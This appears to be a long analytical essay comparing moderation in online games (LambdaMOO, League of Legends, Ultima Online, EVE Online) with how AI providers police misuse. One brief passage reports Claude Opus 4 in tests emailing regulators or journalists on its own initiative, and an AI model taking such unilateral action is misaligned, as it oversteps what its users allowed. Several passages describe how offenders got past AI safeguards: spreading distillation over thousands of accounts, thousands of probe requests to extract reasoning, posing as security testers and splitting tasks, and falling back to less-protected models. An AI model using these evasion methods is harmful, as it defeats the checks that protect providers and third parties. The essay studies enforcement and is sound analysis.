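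Moonshot's requests went through 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, which averages fewer than six per account per day if the network carried nothing else. An account with so little traffic looks much like an ordinary customer's. Spreading requests this thinly takes many more accounts, so it makes sense only if accounts are cheap.

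Anthropic's main response is to act against whole networks. According to its September report, it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together. Like a wave of cheating bans, this gives the reseller no chance to adapt gradually. But Alibaba's second pool of accounts limited the effect of the bans, so investigators need to find reserve accounts before they act.

Linking accounts works better against people who have a main account they care about than against resellers, who have none to lose. Players sometimes test a cheat on a spare League of Legends account and then lose their main one too, because Vanguard, the game's anti-cheat software, recognises the computer. Links can also be misleading, since people who share a household or an office, or who have owned the same computer, may have nothing to do with each other's offences.

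Anthropic can also require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This raises the cost of an account from a few dollars to the price of a convincing identity. At $150, that would stop the reseller in the invented example, but the real price depends on how good the check is. Some cheat sellers have required a photograph of the buyer's driving licence, a check Koskinas suggested Riot could get past because it employs plenty of artists who know how to use Photoshop.

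The closest equivalent to Call of Duty's penalties is to make the model's answers less useful to the offender. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful as training data. A provider could also send suspicious requests to a weaker model. A reseller would still pay for accounts but would have a worse product to sell, and would take longer to realise it had been detected than if it were banned. A careful developer might still notice the switch. One developer in Anthropic's report sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would extract Claude's reasoning.

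There is some evidence that weaker results drive offenders away, though they may move on to other models. Zhipu tried to distil the cyber skills of Claude Fable and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded its attempts. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because, Anthropic says, it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

Quietly switching models would also be unfair to honest customers whom the provider suspects by mistake. A security researcher might rely on a poor answer without knowing that a better model was available, and would have no reason to appeal. Telling users about the switch would solve that problem but also alert offenders. For most requests, telling users still seems better, because a reseller who tests the answers will probably discover the switch anyway, while an honest customer may not.

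### What identity checks cost honest users

Identity checks are probably the strongest of these measures, but also the most intrusive. They let a game company link players' names to their matches, whereas an AI provider could link users' names to conversations about their health, their marriage or a dispute with their employer. Friedman and Resnick observed in 2001 that online support groups for people with AIDS couldn't function without some anonymity, and people now take the same kinds of questions to chatbots.

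If a provider asks for identity documents only when an account looks suspicious, it collects far fewer of them. The burden then falls on people who resemble offenders, such as travellers and people who hide their location for privacy. Some of them will have no acceptable document, and others will refuse to hand one over.

Friedman and Resnick propose a way to make bans last without revealing users' names to the service. A trusted intermediary checks who each person is and certifies only one pseudonym per person for each service. They explain the cryptography with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a slip of paper and seals it inside, and the intermediary signs the outside without opening it, so the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. Neither the intermediary nor the service then knows which person has which pseudonym. Users should wait a while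 before using the pseudonym, or the intermediary could match them to it by the timing.

An AI provider that accepted only such pseudonyms could permanently ban a person without knowing who they were. The system would need additions for companies that require many accounts and for providers that must know a customer's country. Resellers could still pay people to lend out their pseudonyms, but each person could only ever have one, and a ban would use it up.

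## Policing by the users themselves

No operator has enough staff to investigate every complaint, so several have handed part of the job to their users. Users are numerous and unpaid, and in a game some of them saw what happened. The administrators of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, went furthest and tried to stop governing altogether.

### LambdaMOO without its wizards

Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox, opened LambdaMOO for testing in October 1990. Visitors read in its welcome text, quoted in 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*, that what people there say or do "may not always be to your liking". Users built their own rooms, objects and characters from written descriptions. A few administrators, known as wizards, controlled the database and settled quarrels, which exhausted them and earned them much resentment.

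In December 1992 Curtis posted a notice called "LambdaMOO Takes a New Direction". *The Government of LambdaMoo* quotes its central announcement, that "the wizards are pulling out of the discipline/manners/arbitration business". From then on they would be technicians who carried out whatever the community decided, although the community had no procedure for making decisions.

It needed one within four months. In *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993), Julian Dibbell, a journalist who used LambdaMOO, describes what happened. One night in March 1993, a user whose character was called Mr. Bungle entered the living room with a "voodoo doll", a program that made other people's characters appear to do things those people had never typed. He used it to show several of them in forced and violent sex acts. Throwing him out of the room didn't help, because the doll worked at a distance. He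 stopped only when a veteran user trapped him in a virtual cage.

The people involved were mostly students at keyboards in different cities. But the woman in Seattle who played legba, one of the victims, later told Dibbell that she had cried as she wrote about the attack the next evening.

A day later, legba asked for Mr. Bungle to be "toaded", which on LambdaMOO meant deleting both the character and the account. Within 24 hours, as many as 50 users supported her and about a dozen opposed her, though hardly anyone defended Mr. Bungle. LambdaMOO had no rule against what he had done, so some users wanted written laws first, and possibly courts and prisons. Some wanted the wizards back in charge. Others thought that users should protect themselves with the @gag command, which hides everything a chosen person writes. The command would have hidden his text from legba, but everyone else in the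 room would still have seen it.

About 30 users met on the third evening and argued for nearly three hours. Mr. Bungle turned up and called the attack "purely a sequence of events with no consequence on my RL existence" (RL means real life). The meeting broke up without a decision. Soon afterwards a wizard called JoeFeedback, who had said little, deleted Mr. Bungle on his own authority.

Curtis, who had been away, responded by building a voting system into the database and binding the wizards to its results. A proposal had to pass three stages:

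1. Ten users signed a petition, and a wizard checked that it was suitable, precise, technically feasible, safe for the database and unlikely to break outside laws.
2. The petition went to a ballot once its signatures reached 5 per cent of the average number of votes in all ballots.
3. Users voted for two weeks, and the proposal passed if at least twice as many voted for it as against.

Suppose ballots drew 600 votes on average. A petition would then need 30 signatures, and a vote of 390 to 210 would fail even with 65 per cent in favour. This high threshold protected minorities from hasty rules, but made it hard to agree on any rule that a third of the voters disliked.

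The petitions produced an arbitration system in which users could bring cases against each other. The two sides together chose a volunteer judge with at least four months' experience, or got one at random if they couldn't agree. The judge heard both sides and published a decision. Penalties ranged from deleting someone's objects or ordering community service to a temporary ban or toading. Users also gained a command to eject disruptive guests.

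Toading didn't keep Mr. Bungle out for long. Within days a new character, Dr. Jest, was stuffing people into a jar that contained a tiny figure of Mr. Bungle. The same student had apparently got another internet account, and LambdaMOO registered him as a newcomer. A petition to toad Dr. Jest quickly gathered 52 signatures but still hadn't reached a ballot when Dibbell published his article that December. By then Dr. Jest, who was much less aggressive than Mr. Bungle, had stopped logging in.

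In *Virtual(ly) Law* (1996), the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin found a persistent split between users who wanted to make LambdaMOO's law more formal and users who resented having law there at all. The wizards gave up on the experiment that May. They announced that they were "reintroducing wizardly fiat" because, after three and a half years, nobody had found a way to stop disruptive users from creating "an intolerably hostile working environment for the wizards". They had also concluded that they couldn't limit themselves to technical decisions. A technical decision about how much of a database each person may fill, for example, also determines who gets to build.

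JoeFeedback had run into the same difficulty on the night of the meeting. Only a wizard could carry out a sentence, so users who disliked it could blame the wizard, whether or not the wizard had made the decision. The experiment therefore took very little pressure off the administrators, although it gave users a real say in the rules.

### Juries of players

Developers of later games kept the power to make rules and asked players only to judge cases. Riot Games opened the Tribunal for League of Legends in 2011. When a player had been reported enough times, the Tribunal put together a case with the chat logs, the match results and the reporters' comments. Other players read the case on a website and voted to punish or pardon. Riot then applied any penalty.

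Players cast more than 47 million votes in the first year, by Riot's count. In *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015) analysed over 10 million reports against 1.46 million players, about seven each. No support department could have read all those reports with the same care.

Riot said the jurors reached the same verdict as its own staff about 80 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 1.46 million players, staff would have decided about 290,000 cases differently. The figure doesn't show who was right in those cases, and some must have been close calls on which two employees would also have disagreed.

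Adding jurors reduces random mistakes. If each juror is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 will be right about 92 per cent of the time. But players also share attitudes, and if most of them see an insult as normal banter, a bigger jury is more likely to acquit, even if the rules forbid it. Riot at first paid jurors a little game currency when they voted with the majority, which gave them a reason to guess the popular answer without reading the log. It later dropped the payments.

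The Tribunal's main weakness was that a verdict could take days or weeks, while Riot was finding that players improved most when they got the evidence within minutes. Riot took the Tribunal offline in 2014 and replaced it with the automated system for abusive chat, which it had trained partly on players' judgements.

In 2013, Valve introduced Overwatch, a jury system in which Counter-Strike: Global Offensive players judged suspected cheaters and griefers. It is unrelated to Blizzard's game of the same name. Valve invited experienced players with good records to watch part of a match recording, with the suspect's name hidden, and decide whether cheating or griefing was evident beyond a reasonable doubt. Valve gave more weight to reviewers whose past verdicts had been sound and occasionally included test cases.

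VACnet was trained to predict these reviewers' verdicts, and they convicted a far larger share of the suspects it picked than of those reported by players. At a conviction rate of 20 per cent, which is within the range for player reports, the volunteers have to review five suspects to catch one cheater. At 90 per cent, which is within VACnet's range, they catch nine in every ten, so the same number of reviews catches four or five times as many cheaters.

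Valve left this public jury out of Counter-Strike 2, which replaced the game in 2023. Automated detection had probably made it less necessary, and cheats that give only a slight advantage are hard for anyone to spot in a recording. In both games, the jurors' verdicts trained the software that took over most of their work.

### False and organised reports

At least 70 per cent of the Counter-Strike suspects who reached the jury through players' reports were not convicted. Not all of the reports against them were malicious. Some of these suspects were surely cheating too subtly to be convicted, and many reporters had honestly mistaken a very good player's aim for an aimbot. Other reporters were just angry about losing.

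Organised reporting is a more serious problem wherever the number of reports matters. Four friends who play League of Legends with a stranger can all report the stranger after a defeat, and they can recruit other players to do the same. Kwak and colleagues found that opponents became much more likely to report a player when someone in the match asked them to. Riot has since told players that one report from a match has the same effect as nine.

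Operators can guard against false reports by treating a report only as a reason to investigate. A hundred friends can get an innocent player's match sent to Valve's jury, but they can't change the recording the jury reviews. They can still waste the jury's time, so operators may also give less weight to reports from people whose earlier complaints proved unfounded. This discourages careless reporting without requiring operators to prove bad faith, though a group of users with good records could still file false reports against one player.

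### Who could report AI misuse

Someone who misbehaves in a League of Legends match does so among nine other players, and the server records what all ten do. When somebody uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter, the provider may well have a record of the conversation, but no other user is present to report it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* invites users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email or with a thumbs-down button. This helps when the model gives someone bad advice, but a fraudster who asked for a convincing letter and got one has no reason to report it. The company therefore depends heavily on its own monitoring. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and the figure for the following six months was 11.4 million.

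A Tribunal for chatbots would struggle with such numbers, since Riot's jurors took about three years to judge 1.46 million players. It would also invade privacy, because an AI jury would read strangers' questions about their debts and illnesses, whereas Riot's jurors read chat that other players had already seen. In the most dangerous cases, such as help with a biological weapon, the evidence would be unsafe to show to volunteers.

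Several kinds of outsider can partly replace the missing witness.

| Possible witness | What they may notice | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | A scam, a break-in or a bill for a stolen key | Which model the offender used, if any |
| Other platforms | Fake accounts, suspicious payments, coordinated posts | The conversations behind them |
| Researchers | Jailbreaks on forums, weaknesses found in tests | Who uses those methods, and for what |
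| Other AI companies | The same offender on their own service | Requests to a competitor's model |
| The model | Everything in one conversation | The user's other conversations and real identity |

The owner of a stolen API key is in the best position to report misuse, because the provider can look up every request made with the key. Even so, hackers in one of Anthropic's cases used a company's key for about three weeks. Someone who receives a scam email can rarely tell which model wrote it, let alone which account was used, so the provider has little to search for. If the scammer ran an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no provider to report it to.

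Other platforms and AI companies can supply better leads, such as a network address or a cluster of accounts. Anthropic used information from other companies to trace some of the accounts in its distillation cases. But a competitor may have its own reasons for making an accusation, and an outsider can easily fake a screenshot of a chat. Providers can check their own records before acting on either, as Valve did with reports.

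Apart from the user, only the model is present in every case of misuse. When it refuses a request, the provider has a time and an account to examine. But the user controls most of the information the model has about the situation. The state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and split the work into small pieces that looked harmless by themselves.

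AI providers could also give models a way to report users. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes tried to email regulators or journalists about apparent fraud in invented documents when it had email access and instructions to act boldly. A real company's files might look just as damning to a model that had seen only a small part of them, and a malicious user could plant false evidence. A private report to the provider's staff is much safer than a message to the police, because the staff can check it first.

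Anthropic does commit to contacting the authorities in one area. Under its policy, it reports child sexual abuse material and situations where a child may be in imminent danger of abuse. Here the provider acts as the witness, but only after its own systems have detected something.

### The rule against abusing Claude

Anthropic has a rule that somewhat resembles a game's rule against griefing, with the model in the victim's position. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and in effect from 12 November, bars users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule is the last item in a section that otherwise protects people and animals, with bans on bullying, encouraging self-harm and glorifying animal cruelty.

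Anthropic says the measure is meant for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction, and model testing and research are exempt. According to Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, the company's stated reason is its deep uncertainty about whether Claude and similar models might have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake.

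The main means of enforcement predates the rule. Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end a conversation, but only after their repeated refusals and attempts to change the subject have failed. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, adds that Claude won't do this if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others, and that Anthropic hasn't published how often it happens. The user can start a new chat immediately, so this is closer to ejecting a LambdaMOO guest than to toading a player.

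Reports differed on whether abusers could lose their accounts. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the new wording doesn't mention bans. But the sanctions at the start of the policy, which range from a warning to termination of access, apply to all its rules. Anthropic could therefore ban abusers, even if it intends to rely on ending chats.

The rule is worthwhile as a precaution if there is even a small chance that cruelty harms Claude and people lose almost nothing by giving up cruelty that serves no purpose. Estimates of that chance are little more than guesses. Goa reports that Kyle Fish, a researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that Claude is conscious at 15 per cent in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself 15 to 20 per cent. The model's own figure deserves very little weight, because the model learned to talk about itself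 from human writing and Anthropic's training.

Many critics reject the premise. The lawyer Barry Scannell wrote that "you can't be cruel to numbers and maths" (quoted in Verona, 2026, *Anthropic Wants You To Stop Being Mean to Their AI Chatbots*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV have publicly denied that AI could be conscious. If they are right, the rule spares chatbots no suffering and may encourage people to believe that chatbots have feelings. But Scannell only assumes that nothing made of calculations can suffer, which is what the two sides disagree about.

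Another complaint is about priorities. *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot* (Prada, 2026) argues that protecting a chatbot raises questions about how technology companies treat people, and Verona is angry that the industry trained its models on artists' work. Both criticisms of the industry could be right without making the rule wrong, because the rule takes nothing away from artists.

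The most practical objection, which Kimmins raises, is that it isn't clear how Anthropic will distinguish frustration from gratuitous cruelty. Game operators have the same trouble telling griefing from rough play, but they can ask the other player. Here the model is the supposed victim, the only witness, and the one that decides whether to end the conversation. Ending a conversation by mistake does the user little harm, since they can start a new one immediately. A mistaken ban would be much harder to justify if the model's account were the only evidence.

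SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests that the ban could also benefit the user, whose habits might get worse with practice, and everybody else, including the people the user talks to later and future models trained on records of how people treated the current ones. These reasons could hold even if Claude isn't conscious, but only if cruelty carries over from chatbots to people or into training. At the LambdaMOO meeting in 1993, a user proposed the reverse, that people might do better to release violent urges in a virtual world than outside it. The others objected so strongly that he withdrew the idea, though nobody there had evidence either way.

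The most important difference between LambdaMOO and Claude is that people on LambdaMOO could tell an abuser that he had hurt them. Mr. Bungle thought his words had no consequences, and a woman in Seattle could tell him he was wrong. Claude can also tell a user that his words have consequences, but its saying so doesn't show whether anyone was hurt.

The rule also applies only on Anthropic's own service. In late September 2026, a project called the AI Torture Chamber went viral for pushing open-weight models to produce expressions of distress. One of them, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B, ran on a MacBook and generated text describing itself as "broken" while the software altered its internal activity. Many people demanded that someone shut the project down, but its users already had the models on their own machines, where no provider could end the conversation.

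## Separating users and limiting what they can do

An operator has to decide who is at fault before it can ban a griefer or end an abusive chat. It can avoid that decision by removing an ability for everyone, or by offering places with different rules and letting users choose between them. Ultima Online's developers spent more than two years trying to control player killing in one shared world before they made a second world with different rules.

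### Player killing in Ultima Online

When Ultima Online opened in 1997, players outside the towns could kill each other and take their victims' belongings. Gangs ambushed travellers at busy spots, and victims begged outside the banks for money to buy new equipment. "We said 'no boundaries' when we launched," producer Rich Vogel recalls in PC Gamer's *Pioneering MMO designer details the hard lessons learned about griefing*. One woman called because a player had killed her eight-year-old daughter's in-game pet, skinned it and given the girl the meat.

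Raph Koster, the lead designer, had expected players to keep order themselves. In *So Let's Get Practical*, Koster (1998) says that the developers at first gave players no tools for this except safe towns. Players who tried to act as police pointed out that they couldn't keep track of who had done what, so the developers had the server do it by introducing notoriety, a score that rated each character's conduct.

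Koster thought the key flaw of notoriety was that it measured different kinds of behaviour on the same scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a murder took ten points off a player's score and a theft took off two. One murder and five thefts would then lower the score equally, so a traveller who met a stranger on the road couldn't tell from the score which the stranger had committed. Some players also treated another player's bad status as reason enough to kill them. An old Wikipedia article says that other players called these killers "noto-PKs" (PK means player killer) and often considered them griefers too.

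Ultima Online (1998) announced a narrower reputation system in its patch notes of 11 June. Innocent characters had blue names, criminals grey and murderers red. Attacking or robbing an innocent turned a character grey briefly, and five reported murders in a short period turned it red. Red characters couldn't use shops or their bank accounts, and anyone could kill them on sight for a bounty. Because a red name now marked only murderers, it was a more accurate warning. Koster admitted that such a specialised tool wouldn't stop every kind of attack.

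Killers could also exploit these rules. A murder dropped off the count after eight hours of play, so someone who waited that long between victims never turned red. Others deliberately walked into a stranger's area spell, which hurt everyone nearby. The system then marked the stranger as a criminal, and the killer could attack without penalty. The developers later added a second count that faded much more slowly, but by then they were also preparing to divide the world.

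### Felucca and Trammel

The *Ultima Online* expansion Renaissance, released on 4 May 2000, split the game into two mirrored copies of its map, Felucca and Trammel. According to UOGuide's *Ultima Online*, players could still attack others without their consent in Felucca, but not in Trammel. Players could travel between the two, so they didn't have to prove anything to enter Trammel.

Gordon Walton, the executive producer at the time, explained the decision years later. The game had been losing more than 70 per cent of its new players within 60 days, according to MMO Fallout's *Ultima Online*. At a loss of 70 per cent, 300 of every 1,000 newcomers remain after two months. If the loss fell to 40 per cent (an invented figure), 600 would remain, twice as many with no extra recruitment.

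Walton says that the split doubled the number of players. In Engadget's *Crowfall's Gordon Walton on how Trammel impacted classic Ultima Online* (2015), he says that only about 5 per cent of former customers returned to try the new version and very few stayed. But the additional newcomers who stayed far outnumbered the fighters who left.

The doubling is hard to reconcile with other figures. *Best Game Ever*, a post on the game's forum, says subscribers rose from 125,000 to 245,000. But GameSpot's *Ultima Online* reported that the game already had 185,000 when Renaissance came out, and Wikipedia's *Ultima Online* puts the peak at around 250,000 in July 2003, which would be a rise of 35 per cent in three years. Walton may have been counting from an earlier date, or counting active players. Renaissance also added a tutorial and a lot of land for houses, which probably attracted some people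 regardless of the split. I think the split helped the game keep newcomers, but the evidence that it doubled the population is weak.

The killers didn't follow their victims into a world where they couldn't attack them, and they didn't enjoy hunting each other. Like the killers in Bartle's model, they wanted easier prey. They became a smaller minority in the game, and some left. Walton also regretted that the game felt less intense and less real for everyone else once danger was optional.

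Koster had long resisted a simpler form of separation, the "PK switch", a setting that determines whether a character can fight other players. In *A Philosophical Statement on Playerkilling*, he recalls how people got around such switches in text MUDs. A protected player could heal one side in somebody else's fight, or drop healing potions beside a friend. The resulting disputes took up so much of the administrators' time that he expected a switch to be too expensive in a large game, though EverQuest proved him wrong about the cost.

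By 2018, Koster was calling the unrestricted killing "unquestionably a mistake" for the business (*UO postmortem from GDC2018*), but he regretted losing the attempt to let players govern themselves. Once the software prevented attacks, players had less reason to organise militias or make local laws. Koster argues that online services then gave all the power to administrators, and that the largest services stopped using it because doing so cost too much. He wrote, "All power in the hands of Facebook, but Facebook doesn't care."

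The argument about Facebook is speculative, since nobody knows whether player government would have worked any better there. It hadn't worked well in Ultima Online, and Koster concedes that he never found a way for players to police a game of that size. Months after leaving the company, he thought of one that might have worked: punishing killers by taking away their ability to kill. They could still trade, talk and build. This would have been a milder penalty than a ban and less restrictive than Trammel, but somebody would still have had to identify the killers.

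### Riot's chat trial

Riot Games tested a much smaller restriction in League of Legends. Chat with the opposing team had been on by default. Riot switched it off by default, but players could turn it back on in the settings. Jeffrey Lin presented the results in a 2013 conference talk, *The Science Behind Shaping Player Behavior in Online Games*.

Riot's staff again sorted lines of chat into positive, neutral and negative, and compared the week before the change with the week after, according to GameSkinny's *You can't come to Tibbers' tea party, ha!*. At the start, more than 80 per cent of the chat was negative and 8.7 per cent positive, according to the blog Reality is a Game. Zigelman's *How Riot Games Used Science to Curb Toxic Behavior* reports that negative chat fell by 32.7 per cent, neutral chat fell by 1.9 per cent and positive chat rose by 34.5 per cent.

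These percentages could be relative changes, in which case negative chat fell by about a third, or percentage points, in which case it fell from 80 per cent of all lines to about 47. The table shows both calculations, assuming that negative chat started at exactly 80 per cent.

| Type of line | Week before | Week after, if the changes are relative | Week after, if they are percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
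| Negative | 80.0% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Neutral | 11.3% | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Positive | 8.7% | 11.7% | 43.2% |
| Total | 100% | 76.6% | 99.9% |

The second reading is more likely, because shares have to add up to 100 per cent. The first could be right only if the figures compare numbers of lines and total chat fell by almost a quarter, but Zigelman says that conversations didn't decline. So positive lines probably rose from about one in 11 to more than two in five, a larger effect than most accounts of the talk suggest.

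Cummings, who attended the talk, reports that the share of matches with no chat was 46 to 47 per cent both before and after the change. Riot concluded that shielding players from abuse stops it from spreading. Kotaku's *Fighting Online Abuse Isn't About Trolls, It's About Community* offers a simpler explanation, that even a small hurdle makes abuse less common, since a player who has just died has to open a menu before insulting the person responsible. The results fit both explanations. The trial also had no comparison group, and the players who turned the chat back on may have been friendlier than the rest. The number of people chatting in each match could have fallen even though the share of matches with some chat stayed the same.

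The default setting didn't solve the problem. Riot Games' *Disabling /All Chat* (2021) announced that the company would completely turn off chat between opponents in the matches it arranges, because verbal abuse was rising and the bad exchanges outweighed the good. Riot kept team chat, where abuse also occurred, because teammates need it to coordinate. GamesIndustry.biz quotes Riot's apology to players who "just want to compliment your lane opponent's skin" (a character's costume). According to Number13, chat between opponents stayed off after a test in the regions that had taken part and stayed on elsewhere.

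Riot didn't need to know who was going to be abusive, which helps a lot when most of the abuse comes from people who usually behave. It also couldn't ban an innocent player by mistake. But every friendly player lost the same feature as the abusive ones, and they had no decision to appeal. Riot sensibly treated the two kinds of chat differently, because a restriction is easier to justify when honest users have little need for what it removes.

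### One model with two sets of safeguards

AI providers can't copy Trammel directly, because most victims of AI misuse are outside the service. Providers can instead keep dangerous abilities away from most users.

In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 is available only through "trusted access" programmes and has safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. As with Riot's chat, the restricted version is the default. But League of Legends players could change the chat setting themselves, whereas a biologist who wants Mythos 5.1 needs Anthropic's approval.

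Anthropic had taken a stricter approach in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Some evidence suggests that restricted release keeps out at least one kind of offender. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although seven Chinese developers targeted its public models. A reseller can open thousands of accounts with stolen cards, but those accounts are little use if somebody checks each applicant. Anthropic may have missed an attempt.

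Vetting matters most where a doctor and a poisoner could make the same request. One researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, and then to build software to optimise them. The researcher's stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also included starting points for paralysing compounds. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because its purpose is to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

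Anthropic concludes that no classifier can allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, because classifiers can't reliably identify what the user intends. Anthropic says trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. These would check the person's account and institution, and keep enough data to notice misuse. It adds that other companies have taken similar steps in biology, but doesn't name them.

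The argument against relying on classifiers alone is convincing, but vetting has a similar weakness. It can establish who people are and where they work, but not what they intend. The venom researcher's work was part of a state-supported programme, so a check might have confirmed that the institution was real. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, not for the toxin research.

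Credentials can mislead in cybersecurity too. One extortionist in the same report claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. Companies pay these bounties to people who report security flaws, so on an application for trusted access, the payments would look like evidence of honest work.

Felucca had an advantage because everyone who entered it had accepted the risk of attack. The closest equivalent in security work is a test in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems. An AI provider can check the tester's identity once, but it would have to confirm consent from the owner of each new target. Otherwise, a vetted tester could use the same model against a company that never agreed to be tested.

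### What honest researchers lose

Even good vetting can exclude many more honest people than criminals. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people, ten of them criminals, apply for a restricted ability. If the provider's checks admit 80 per cent of the honest applicants and 10 per cent of the criminals, they exclude 198 honest people and nine criminals.

| Policy | Honest people with access | Criminals with access |
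|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 990 | 10 |
| Vetted access | 792 | 1 |
| Closed to everyone | 0 | 0 |

Vetting keeps out nine criminals and 198 honest people, or 22 honest people for each criminal. That is justified if the ability could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not if it helps with petty fraud. The honest people who fail are also unlikely to be a random selection, because an independent security researcher or a student has less paperwork to show than an employee of a large laboratory, even if their work is just as useful.

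The same problem arises when a provider excludes whole institutions. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Excluding those institutions stops the few worrying projects along with many harmless ones.

When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1, it said the model took "important steps" towards addressing customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. The feedback on safeguards presumably included complaints that the previous version, Fable 5, refused legitimate work. The announcement is weak evidence about how often this happened, because a few badly affected customers can produce a lot of feedback. A useful measure would be the share of security researchers and biologists whose legitimate requests the model refused.

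The complaint about data retention conflicts with Anthropic's plans for trusted access. A drug company may not want a provider to store conversations about an unpublished compound, and a security firm may not want it to store details of clients' vulnerabilities. But Anthropic says researchers at state institutions of concern have abused zero data retention ("ZDR"), an arrangement in which the provider doesn't keep a customer's conversations. A vetted user may therefore have to give up some confidentiality in return for fewer refusals. Players who chose Felucca didn't have to make a similar trade, because their choice didn't require anyone to trust them.

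### Where Zhipu went instead

The best-documented case of displacement in Anthropic's report concerns Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu wanted training data that would improve the model's hacking skills. Its researchers used public databases of software flaws to write "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find hidden text. They needed a stronger model to solve the challenges.

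After Claude Fable's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's first attempt, Zhipu's staff turned to two models they considered less well protected. According to Anthropic, they used another American company's leading model as their main source of solutions and the older Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade its answers.

Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but they don't seem to have hindered Zhipu much, since it could still copy from another leading model. The case shows that the attack moved to that model, but whether it succeeded there is unclear because it is unknown how much the copied solutions contributed to GLM-5.3's high cyber scores.

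Some users turn to a second provider without giving up on the first. Anthropic lists "multi-model fallback" among the methods that researchers at state institutions of concern use to evade its controls. The term generally means sending a request to a second model when the first refuses. If this is automated, the switch takes seconds, and the strictest provider may only delay these users briefly.

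There is less evidence on where game cheaters go. Blackburn and colleagues found players on a Team Fortress 2 server whom Valve had banned for cheating in another game, but their data don't show whether those players cheated on that server too. After the split, Ultima Online's killers had several places to go, including EverQuest servers reserved for fighting between players and unofficial Ultima Online servers that players ran under their own rules. In Ultima Codex's *Raph Koster on Ultima Online's Influence*, Koster says that the unofficial servers had hundreds of thousands of players at their peak, more than the official ones. He doesn't connect their growth with the split, and many of the servers were in China, where the game never officially launched.

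Changing games is probably harder than changing models. Cheaters who leave League of Legends give up their rank, their purchases and often the friends they played with, and a different game may not be a satisfying substitute. Zhipu needed correct solutions to its challenges, and it mattered much less which model wrote them, so its substitute may have been nearly as good as its first choice. Koster noticed in 1998 that determined killers will also change their methods, and will follow or insult people they can't attack. That makes Trammel's protection incomplete, but an insult does less damage than losing everything a character owns.

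The consequences also reach further than they do in games. A cheater who moves to another game spoils it for the players there, but Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, so people who had nothing to do with the distillation can now use the result. Anthropic could also apply Fable's stricter cyber safeguards to Opus 4.6, but honest customers who rely on the older model would then get more refusals, and Zhipu would still have had the other company's model.

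## Scams and stolen accounts

Scammers in virtual worlds usually need only ordinary chat and trade, because their victims hand over the goods willingly. Operators can hardly remove those features, so most forbid scams instead. According to Kotaku's *Eve Online Scams Aren’t Just Legal, They’re Encouraged*, many operators employ staff who restore stolen goods and punish the thieves. But CCP, the developer of EVE Online, lets players deceive one another in most ways.

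### Permitted theft in EVE Online

CCP Games' *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* confirms that scamming, confidence tricks and theft are within the rules of EVE Online, but threatens a ban for anyone who uses a charity as a front. Players also may not sell the game's currency, ISK, for real money. CCP Falcon's *EVE Online Terms of Service Update* (2013) clarifies that the ban on impersonation covers third parties as well as CCP's own staff. Carter's *Massively Multiplayer Dark Play* draws on interviews with 22 players to argue that scamming in EVE is a form of combat that relies on social skill instead of aim or speed. This argument applies better to players who know the rules than to newcomers who learn them by being robbed.

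The largest thefts tend to be committed by insiders. IBTimes UK's *EVE Online corporate thief steals $13,000 worth of assets in daring heist* describes how a player called Non Erata spent six months in Vanguard Frontiers, a corporation (an organised group of players). Non Erata used five other accounts to help rise through the ranks, befriended the directors, paid for chat channels and trained new members. After becoming a director, Non Erata stole assets worth 600 billion ISK (the game's currency), or about $13,000. CCP, the game's developer, did not ban the thief.

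Non Erata's six months of useful work were in effect the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe. In their model the gain from a betrayal is fixed, but in EVE it grows with trust, because a director can take far more than a recruit. The $13,000 was a reasonable return on that work.

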